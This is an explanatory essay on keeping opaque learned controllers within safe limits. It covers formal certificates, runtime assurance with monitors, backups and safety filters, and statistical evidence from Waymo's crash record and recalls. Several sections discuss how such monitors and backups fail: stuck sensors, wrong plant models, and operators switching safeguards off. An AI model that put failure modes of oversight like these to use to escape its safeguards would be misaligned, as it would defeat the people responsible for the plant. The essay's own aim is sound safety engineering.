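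One approach is to compute reachable sets. The verifier starts with all the states the plant might be in, bounds what the controller could do in any of them, and uses a model of the plant to find every state that could come next. It repeats this for each step and checks that no set contains a dangerous state.

The sets can grow for the same reason that the interval bounds in the small network were loose. Let x be the tank's level minus its target, in centimetres, and suppose the controller removes half of this error at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that doesn't track how the correction depends on x computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next error. After ten steps, its bound on the error is about 58 centimetres, when the real error is below a thousandth of a centimetre. Better tools track how the action depends on the state,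 but each step can still loosen the bounds, and the result covers only a limited time.

A certificate can cover unlimited time. To show that the tank settles, the engineer looks for a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. It works like a measure of the energy left in the system. For the tank, V = x² is enough:

V(next) = (0.5 · x)² = 0.25 · x² < x² whenever x is not 0

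To show that the tank never overflows, the engineer can use a barrier function B. It must be negative in every dangerous state, and whenever it is zero or more, it must stay so after the next step. If the rim is 3 centimetres above the target, B = 3 − |x| meets both conditions. A tank that starts with B at zero or more can then never overflow. Engineers can also enforce a barrier condition while the plant runs, instead of proving in advance that the controller obeys it.

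For complicated plants, researchers train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, V or B. Nobody needs to understand this network either. The researchers combine it with the controller and the plant model into one large function, and a verifier checks the conditions for every state in a region. They can use any counterexample it finds to train the certificate further.

### Results for physical systems

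Several of the competition's benchmarks concern vehicles, aircraft or power grids. The table gives the winning tool's results.

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Whether a Lyapunov condition holds for a learned controller | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates | Whether learned barrier-type certificates hold for simulated control tasks | 6 | 6 | 0 |
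| Adaptive cruise control | Properties of a cruise-control network | 34 | 16 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | Whether a camera-based controller stays close to simple formulas | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Power flow | Whether predicted generator settings respect the grid's limits | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Aircraft maintenance | Predictions of how long a component will last | 45 | 17 | 0 |

The quadrotor and safety-certificate benchmarks come closest to a proof about a whole control loop. The quadrotor's controller and certificate are tiny, but only two tools could prove anything about them. The safety-certificate benchmark includes each certificate as first trained and after further training, which probably explains why its results split evenly between proofs and counterexamples.

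The taxiing result offers a way to combine an opaque controller with a readable one. The verifier proved that in each of 59 regions the network's output stays within a fixed margin of a linear formula. An engineer can then analyse the formula and treat the network's deviation from it as an unknown, bounded disturbance, as in robust control.

Like the network that AlphaEvolve improved, the power-flow networks choose generator settings. The proofs show that these settings do not break the grid's limits by more than a set tolerance when demand varies slightly from a known pattern. They do not cover very different patterns of demand, and the variations used in the benchmark do not exactly match physical laws, according to its developers.

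On the 50 cruise-control problems, the winner reported 34 proofs and two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one problem has both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither answer. The conflict probably arose because their rules accept a counterexample that breaks the property only within a rounding tolerance. An engineer can avoid such conflicts by proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs.

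All these results concern models and benchmark networks, not equipment in service. The National Academies committee says engineers have combined control theory with machine learning to put guardrails around learned controllers, but that most robotics problems are too complex for such methods.

### What a proof can leave out

Ideally, a proof about a driving network would show that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead. But no formula defines which combinations of pixels show a pedestrian. If engineers had one, they could use it in place of the network. Without one, a verifier cannot prove that the network is right about pictures nobody has labelled.

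Researchers often prove only that small changes to a particular picture do not change the network's answer. One benchmark in the competition tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object after its camera moves slightly. The winner proved this in 93 of 100 cases, but the movements can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another network was trained to be easy to verify and classified 83.5% of small test images correctly. Even so, a verifier could prove that the answer was both right and stable for only 66% of the test images when each colour value could change by less than 1%.

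Another workaround uses a second network to generate the camera's view. In the taxiing benchmark, this network takes the aircraft's position and heading, along with two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces an image for the controller. Engineers can then state a property in terms of position and heading. The proof covers only images the second network can generate, so it doesn't apply to a wet runway at dusk if the network never generates one. The National Academies committee describes a similar problem with methods that detect unfamiliar conditions. These methods depend on the training data varying in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

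The plant model can also be wrong. Suppose the tank's pump is g times as strong as the model says. The next error is then

x(next) = (1 − 0.5 · g) · x

The tank still settles if g lies between 0 and 4, so the result holds even for a pump that is three times too strong. Engineers can write a range for g into the property and prove it for every pump in that range, but they have to choose the range and identify everything that belongs in the model. Five of these controllers acting on the same tank have the same effect as a pump five times as strong, which is outside the range where the tank settles, so a result correctly proved for one controller no longer holds when four more are installed.

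Models are especially hard to get right when conditions change. According to the National Academies committee, drones with learned controllers beat a Swiss champion on a race track, but human champions easily beat them after a small change to the track. A proof about the original track would still hold, but it would not cover the changed one.

Finally, the property being proved may not cover the hazard. A controller that never switches on the pump satisfies any rule against overflow but lets the tank run dry. At Moerdijk, engineers could have proved that the reactor's controls followed the restart procedure, but the procedure was dangerous with the new catalyst. A verifier checks only the properties people give it, so somebody still has to understand the plant well enough to choose them.

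### Asking AI for the proof

Some researchers want AI systems to supply proofs along with their designs. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 others, including Clark Barrett, who worked on Reluplex. It has three parts. A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that a separate program can check.

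The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI system could search for a controller and a barrier function in ways nobody can follow. A short program that people have examined would then check the two conditions. If the check succeeds, it doesn't matter whether the AI that produced the design was trustworthy. People would need to understand the world model, the specification and the checker, but not the controller.

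AI systems have become much better at the proof-finding part of this work. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a computer-checked proof. AI can also write the verifiers. Researchers at Stony Brook University took two months to create Vibecheck with the programming tool Claude Code. It was the runner-up in the verification competition and gave no answers that the organisers counted as wrong.

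Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its first director. One intended use was balancing the electricity grid. ARIA originally planned to fund specialised AI systems for the task as well as the mathematical tools, but it has since focused more on the tools because general-purpose AI was improving so quickly.

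Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. He argued that a strong guarantee about the world would require far more detailed and accurate models and measurements than people can obtain, especially for anything that involves living things. Better ways of finding proofs do not answer this objection, because even a flawless proof does not make the underlying model more detailed or accurate.

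Supporters such as Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, reply that the proposal was never a promise of certainty. Its guarantees depend on a world model, as do the calculations behind bridges and aircraft. A model can also be made deliberately cautious by including every pump strength that the evidence allows, rather than a single value. If that range is too wide, however, there may be no controller that passes.

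Dickson's objection is strongest for AI that acts in the open world, and weaker for a tank or a distillation column, where engineers already have usable models and can measure their errors. A power grid falls in between. Engineers understand the physics of its lines well, but before the Iberian blackout some power stations had protection thresholds below the required limits. A world model that assumed they followed the rules would have been wrong about one of the most important facts. To catch the error, operators would have needed to inspect those settings or notice during operation that the grid no longer behaved like the model.

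## Can a simpler system keep an opaque controller within limits?

Engineers can also add a simpler system that watches the plant as it runs and overrides the learned controller before it can break a limit. This arrangement, known as runtime assurance, requires no prior proof about the controller. It works with any controller because the simpler system checks the proposed actions, not the reasoning behind them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the Robotarium, a robotics laboratory where outsiders run the robots over the internet with programs the staff have not verified. Software checks the commands as the robots move and alters any that would cause a collision.

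### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms, keeping the safety of one and gaining the features of the other. Simplex pairs a primary controller that performs well but hasn't been fully verified with a backup that performs modestly but is simple enough to verify. A monitor tracks the state of the controlled system, and a switching rule determines which controller's output reaches the valves or motors.

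Software that sorts a list can work in the same way. A fast, complicated program sorts the list first, and a short program checks that every item is present and in order. If the check fails, a slow but proven method sorts the list again. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program is full of errors. But nobody can undo an overflow in a physical plant, so control has to switch to the simpler system before the plant reaches its limit.

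It also has to happen while the backup can still succeed. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The switching rule therefore looks ahead:

1. Take the action that the primary controller proposes.
2. Predict the state the plant will be in after that action.
3. Simulate the backup taking over from that state.
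4. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and reaches a state where the backup can hold it indefinitely, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, use the backup now.

Suppose the plant starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. Every action that passes the test leads to another such state. If an action fails the test, the backup takes over from the current state, where it can still keep the plant safe. This argument does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the safety analysis. The argument can fail if the predictions come from a wrong model of the plant.

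### A tank with a 10-metre limit

Imagine a storage tank whose level must never exceed 10 metres. A learned controller sets the inlet valve, and the backup can do only one thing, which is to shut it. The level can rise by 2 metres a minute. The valve takes half a minute to shut, the monitor reads the level every 0.1 minutes, and each reading can be wrong by 0.2 metres. The backup needs room for all of this:

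rise while the valve shuts: 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m

rise between two readings: 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m

sensor error: 0.2 m

switching level: 10 − 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 8.6 m

In the worst case, the monitor reads just under 8.6 metres when the true level is almost 8.8, so it does nothing. By the next reading, the level has reached 9.0. The monitor then signals the valve to shut, and the level stops rising at 10.0. This calculation is cautious because it assumes full flow until the valve has closed.

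This calculation requires no knowledge of the network, but the resulting limit leaves the top 1.4 metres of the tank unused. More generally, Ullrich and colleagues say that replacing AI with a traditional system at a safety threshold works in many settings but limits what the AI can do. A valve that shuts in 0.2 minutes would raise the switching level to 9.2 metres, so the engineer can give the controller more freedom by buying a faster valve, without learning anything new about the network.

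The rule also needs a condition for returning control to the learned controller. If control returned as soon as the level dropped below 8.6 metres, the valve might open and shut repeatedly. The engineer can prevent this by keeping the backup in control until the level has fallen to, say, 8 metres.

For the tank, one number separates the states the backup can handle from those it cannot. For an aircraft, the boundary depends on speed, attitude and the terrain ahead, so the computer usually simulates the recovery during flight.

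### Slowing down instead of switching

Switching to the backup can be abrupt. If the learned controller is filling the tank at full speed, the backup starts to shut the valve when the level reaches 8.6 metres, which interrupts the process. A safety filter instead changes the controller's proposed action only as much as necessary to keep the system within limits.

Many filters use a barrier function, which engineers also use in offline proofs. When they use it to decide which actions to allow, they call it a control barrier function. For the tank, let B be the distance between the measured level and 8.6 metres. The filter enforces

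permitted rise per minute = 1 · B

where the 1 is a constant, in units of "per minute", that the engineer chooses. The table shows what happens when the learned controller asks for a rise of 1.5 metres a minute.

| Measured level (m) | Permitted rise (m per minute) | Rise after filtering (m per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 8.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
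| 8.6 | 0 | 0 |

At 8.0 metres, the filter cuts the request from 1.5 to 0.6, but it would let a request for 0.4 through unchanged. The permitted rise shrinks with the remaining distance to 8.6 metres, so the level rises more and more slowly as it gets closer. When a controller sets several valves at once, a computer solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe combination closest to the requested one.

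A larger constant gives the controller more freedom but requires faster equipment. The filter starts to restrict full flow at 6.6 metres with a constant of 1, but only at 8.4 metres with a constant of 10. From 8.4 metres, full flow would raise the level to 8.6 metres in 0.1 minutes, but the valve takes five times as long to shut. The engineer should therefore keep the switch to the backup at 8.6 metres as a second safeguard.

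Neither the filter nor the backup works if the inlet leaks, because neither can drain the tank. If a leak raised the level by 0.1 metres a minute with the valve shut, the level would go from 8.6 to 10 metres in 14 minutes.

### Ground-collision avoidance

Some of the best evidence for runtime assurance comes from F-16 fighters, where the primary controller is the pilot. Weber reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.

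In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system. In earlier tests, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

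Auto GCAS works without identifying why the aircraft is diving, because the right response is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted. Its record supports the view that people can limit a controller they do not understand, at least where the danger is easy to define and one simple manoeuvre nearly always avoids it.

### Learned controllers in flight

The X-62A, the modified F-16 that learned agents flew in mock combat in 2023, has also tested a safety filter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe 14 tests over five flights in September 2024. The primary controller was a human pilot whose instructions included trying to break the limits. The filter mixed the pilot's command with that of a backup, which would make a level 180-degree turn:

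command = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup's command

When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft approaches the point where the backup could barely recover, λ rises towards 1.

The filter kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area, even when the pilot repeatedly steered towards it. Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but the tests showed some minor problems. The g-force slightly exceeded its 4 g limit because the real aircraft responded to commands less smoothly than the simplified model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a hazard that none of the filter's limits covered.

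The next step is to apply a filter like this to a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested this in simulation, using a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and a detailed model of the X-62A built from flight data. In April 2026, an AI agent flew the real aircraft through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet, using live data from an infrared sensor. A parallel programme tested rules that keep autonomous agents within limits set by operators. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) describes both the flights and the programme but gives no results for the rules. The published evidence for filters on real aircraft therefore still comes mainly from flights with human pilots.

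In earlier tests on a smaller machine, the filtering method that Singletary and colleagues used stopped a quadrotor drone from over 100 kilometres an hour before it crossed an invisible boundary. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that existing filters for cars mostly deal with immediate dangers such as collisions or leaving the road. A command can pass such a filter and still prevent the car from finishing its trip, for example by using up the battery.

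Runtime assurance might also make learned controllers easier to certify. In April 2024, a US Air Force test official told Breaking Defense that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. With runtime assurance, a regulator could concentrate on the monitor and the backup. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, describes how to implement runtime assurance with a Simplex design, and a later version also allows other kinds of filter. Hobbs and colleagues call this approach a near-term path to certification, but they still want some evidence that the primary controller is safe, since every flight would depend on the backup if the primary constantly proposed dangerous actions.

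### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

The tank's monitor shuts the valve at 8.6 metres whether or not the current conditions are new to the network. A second monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions can hand over control earlier, before a poor decision brings the plant close to its limit. It can also help where nobody can express the danger as a simple limit.

People can check some conditions themselves. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes a plan to test a neural network that flies one aircraft in formation with another. The plan allowed only daytime flights that the team had scripted or planned and tried in simulation, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

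Software can check whether each measurement is within the range of the training data, but this misses new combinations of measurements. The training data may include cold weather and heavy demand, but never both at once. A better check measures how far the current readings are from the most similar training examples. The engineer then has to set the maximum acceptable distance.

Conformal prediction gives one answer. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). Suppose a model predicts the tank's level one minute ahead. The engineer collects 99 predictions that played no part in training, compares each with what happened, and sorts the errors by size. To be right 95% of the time, the method uses the error with rank

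(99 + 1) · 0.95 = 95

If the 95th smallest error is 0.3 metres, the method extends each new prediction by 0.3 metres in both directions. A prediction of 8.1 metres becomes a range of 7.8 to 8.4, and the learned controller stays in control. A prediction of 8.4 becomes 8.1 to 8.7, so the monitor switches control to the backup.

The guarantee has a short proof. If the new case is like the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it is one of the 95 smallest is 95%. The proof works for any model, including one that nobody can understand.

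Its main assumption is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change of season, a worn pump or a retrained controller can break this assumption, and that is when people most want a warning. Readings from a running plant also depend on earlier readings and on the controller's own actions. Some versions adjust to gradual change, but their guarantees are weaker or hold only over the longer term.

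Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average. If 90% of cases occur in calm weather and the ranges are right in 98% of those, they could be right in only 68% of cases during storms:

0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.95

Stricter guarantees need much more data. To promise at most one error in a million, the engineer needs about a million past cases. The National Academies committee describes a similar gap in image recognition. The best system it cites classified 97% of test images correctly, but safety engineers often require an error rate of one in a billion.

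The same method can flag unfamiliar inputs. The engineer scores each of the 99 old cases for how unusual it looks, and the monitor raises an alarm if a new case scores higher than all of them. If the cases are exchangeable, at most 1% of ordinary inputs will cause a false alarm. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the monitor will still miss a dangerous new situation that scores as ordinary. At ten readings a minute, a 1% rate could mean 144 false alarms a day.

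### When the monitor has the wrong picture

A monitor cannot correct an error in the data it uses. If the tank's gauge sticks at 7 metres, the learned controller and the monitor will both calculate that there is plenty of room.

On 11 December 2005, a gauge stuck while a tank was filling at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, so the control room saw a steady level. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was nearly full, but it did not work. According to the British regulators' *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011), the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the right position, and nobody on site knew this. The fuel overflowed and its vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The same faults would have defeated the safeguards around a learned controller, although none was involved here.

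A different kind of sensor helps the monitor. Radar, for example, can detect an object that the camera software has failed to recognise. The monitor can also compare readings that should agree. If a flow meter shows fuel entering the tank but the level gauge does not change, at least one instrument is wrong. Auto GCAS runs checks like this on its own inputs. When it finds a fault, it does not start a recovery, because a false reading might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This leaves the pilot without protection while the fault lasts.

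### When there is no safe place to stop

With the valve shut, the tank can stay as it is indefinitely. An aeroplane can circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit. A power grid has no comparable safe state, so its backup has to keep balancing supply and demand, which requires reserves.

Suppose a learned controller trades electricity from a battery, and the backup needs 200 megawatts from it for 15 minutes while a gas power station starts up. That is 50 megawatt-hours, so the monitor must block any trade that would leave less in the battery, even if the grid looks healthy. Before the Iberian blackout, operators had disconnected some of the equipment they needed minutes later to lower the voltage. A monitor that checked only the present voltage would not have prevented that.

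Limits can also conflict. For example, an aircraft may have to cross a forbidden boundary to avoid hitting the ground. Someone has to decide in advance which limit matters more. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would.

A backup for a whole grid could be as hard to verify as the learned controller. One solution is to check each recovery plan instead of the software that produces it, so that even a neural network can suggest plans. The monitor simulates every new plan, and if none passes, the system follows the last one that did. But simulations become less reliable the longer the period they cover. Pulling up an aircraft takes seconds, while restoring a grid can take hours, so this works better for aircraft. At Yokkaichi, where conventional automation had failed, the fallback still depends on operators as well as on limits and interlocks.

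Runtime assurance adds its own software and hardware, which can fail or be attacked. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using it if a simple controller can perform the task.

### When people turn it off

Operators may switch off a safeguard that interferes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot predicted that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions.

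To find out when an automatic recovery would interfere with pilots, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers used the results to decide that a recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. Pilots can also choose a setting with smaller margins for low flying, interrupt a recovery, or turn the system off. Having the off switch made them trust the system more.

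The tank's operators face a similar choice. If the learned controller is rewarded for keeping the tank as full as possible, it may keep reaching the 8.6-metre limit all day. The backup would then intervene routinely, and managers may want to raise the limit to 9 metres to stop the interruptions. That would be safe only with a faster valve. Training the network to keep the water further below the limit would also reduce the interruptions, without reducing the safety margin.

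### What people still have to understand

The person responsible for the tank has to understand the limit and the backup, but not why the network wanted to keep filling.

Staff also have to time the valve regularly to check that the backup still works as assumed, just as someone at Buncefield had to know what the padlock was for. If the valve becomes stiff and takes 0.8 minutes to shut, the level can rise by 1.6 metres after the order to close and reach 10.6 metres. Staff may not notice the problem in normal operation, because a good controller seldom lets the level get near the limit.

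Knowing the limit and the backup is enough to prevent an overflow, but not to judge whether the network is wasting energy or wearing out the pump. A record of overrides gives some warning that the network's behaviour has changed. If the monitor used to override the network twice a month and now does it every day, the network, the plant or the conditions may have changed. The staff can return to conventional control before finding out which it was.

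## How much evidence shows that an opaque controller is safe enough?

The National Academies committee contrasts 97.0% accuracy in image recognition with a safety baseline of one error in a billion, which seems to mean that the best classifier it cites is wrong 30 million times as often as the baseline allows.

But the two figures measure different things. The 97.0% is the share of pictures labelled correctly. The committee gives no unit for the one in a billion, but in aviation, where the figure is best known, it means one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, so a 3% error rate means 1,080 wrong labels an hour. Most would do no harm. For example, the test's thousand categories include many breeds of dog, and a car should brake for a dog of any breed. The dangerous errors persist from one picture to the next, as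 in Tempe, where Uber's software took more than four seconds to recognise the emergency.

The target also applies to the whole system rather than to the classifier. The National Academies committee says that existing learning methods cannot close the gap alone, so engineers have to reach the target with components that individually fall short of it. The target depends on the use. In the committee's examples, traffic lights might need only the lowest of four standard safety levels, while an airliner's electronic flight controls need the highest.

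### The rule of three

Suppose a controller fails at a steady but unknown rate of λ times an hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λ · n). Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would give the controller less than a 5% chance of getting through the test. The highest rate they cannot rule out is given by

e^(−λ · n) = 0.05, so λ · n ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3/n

To show that a controller fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers need 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years with one unit running day and night, or about 342 years with a thousand identical units. A single failure during that time would raise the required total to about 4.7 billion hours.

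The same rule applies to good records from real plants. ENEOS Materials says its learned controller at Yokkaichi has run for more than four years without causing a problem. Even if nobody had changed the model in that time, four years without a problem would show only that it causes one less than about once every 16 months, though the true rate may be far lower.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for a faster way to establish reliability. They found that extrapolating from how quickly testers find and fix faults also takes impractically long at such low failure rates. Engineers can instead run several separately written programs and combine their outputs by voting. This helps if the programs fail independently, but nobody can confirm their independence without a similarly long test.

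Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a system has run for t hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, a simple statistical model gives

chance of another s hours without failure = t / (t + s)

After a program has run for a thousand hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another thousand without failing is only one in two. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that a program might be reliable enough for an airliner, but argued that nobody could know this in advance from testing. At the 2022 accident rate, someone who flew every day would on average have a fatal accident after about 25,000 years, but the industry knows this rate only because it has already flown so much.

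Both papers were about programs that people had written and could read, so replacing a neural network with readable code would not remove the limit. It would give engineers more indirect evidence, because they could trace each line to a written requirement and explain why a result in one condition should hold in another. They usually cannot do either with a learned component. A mathematical proof can replace testing for the properties it covers, but engineers still have to test whether the model behind the proof is right.

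### What Waymo's record shows

Human drivers are a much easier standard to test against than one failure in a billion hours. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the rule of three to them in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test drives alone.

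Waymo has since driven almost that far, mostly with paying customers. Its cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and the company publishes the data behind this comparison:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
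| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash record is the strongest case for judging an opaque system by its results. People can count crashes without understanding the network, and the difference between Waymo's rate and the human rate is far too large to be due to chance. Waymo weights the human rates towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate.

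In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also reports a large reduction. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

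The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes with airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by about as much. This is a good answer, but the record covers a whole service, including several kinds of sensor and remote staff who advise the cars, so it shows little about how the networks would perform alone.

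Waymo's comparison also provides little evidence about deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to judge them separately. If there had been no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human figure that Kalra and Paddock used. One fatal crash raises that limit to about 1.7. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one, in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. That crash counts because Waymo's comparison, like the human figures, includes crashes regardless of fault.

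### New software, old record

Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too little data for each. The average therefore describes the fleet's past performance better than the performance of the version that will be on the road tomorrow.

Waymo's school bus recall shows how difficult it is to establish that an opaque controller is safe enough. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on. The software had given too much weight to not blocking other vehicles, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo finished updating every car on 17 November 2025. The school district in Austin then reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A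 year later, NHTSA was investigating whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under investigation had happened after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Crash counts are slow to reveal a bad update. At Waymo's average rate, a new version that drives 5 million miles should have three or four injury crashes. If the update doubled the rate, it would have about seven, but a version with an unchanged rate would also have seven or more about one time in 18. Crashes with serious injuries have happened about once every 90 million miles, so a doubling of that rate could go undetected through many updates.

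Engineers can learn more by running the new version on recorded situations that the old one handled well, or by letting it run alongside the old one without controlling anything and examining every disagreement. Neither method fully shows what would happen if the new version were in control, because its actions would change the situation. The National Academies committee also wants monitoring built into the equipment and periodic audits, since a model's performance can degrade when its surroundings change, even if nobody has retrained it.

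### A ban without a crash

Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, but in 2025 the company started carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It paused freeway trips in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and resumed them in July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). In between, it recalled thousands of cars, some of which had driven past signs saying that a ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

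The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

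Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so they would not have changed its crash figures even if those figures had included freeways. A system can have a low crash rate on city streets and a serious weakness on another kind of road. The regulator could see the weakness without understanding the software or waiting for someone to be hurt. Near misses are more common than crashes, and eleven in 40 days gave the regulator enough evidence to act.

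A human driver who knows what cones mean on a street will usually recognise them on a freeway, but engineers have to test whether a learned controller's skill carries over. Waymo was still working on a fix in late November and kept its cars off freeways nationwide while it did so. It could narrow the operating domain in this way without an explanation of the fault.

### Adding up weaker evidence

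No single test is long enough, so engineers combine several kinds of evidence. Releasing a system in stages limits the harm while they learn. Waymo starts with trials on closed courses and then tests on public roads in phases (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). ENEOS let its policy only recommend settings for six months before allowing it to control the valves. Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests why each stage should be only modestly larger than the last. If a company knows nothing except that its fleet has run for t hours without a failure, the chance of reaching 10t hours without one is one in ten.

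Simulation can concentrate on rare situations. Suppose a car meets a closed freeway lane once every 10,000 miles, and it handles 3,000 simulated closures without an error. By the rule of three, it fails in fewer than one closure in 1,000, which is less than once in 10 million miles. Showing this on the road would take 30 million miles of driving. The result depends on knowing how common closures are and on simulating them realistically. If road crews set out cones in a pattern the simulator never produces, the 3,000 successes are not evidence that the car can handle that pattern.

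The committee therefore wants physical test sites mainly to check the simulators. For instance, a simulated radar should show the same false objects that reflections produce in a real one. But even a perfect simulator covers only the situations somebody has put into it.

Independent layers reduce the amount of testing enormously. Imagine that a learned controller lets a tank's level run away once in 1,000 hours, a separate shut-off fails once in 10,000 attempts, and an overflow pipe is blocked once in 100. The tank then overflows at a rate of

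1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 = one per billion hours

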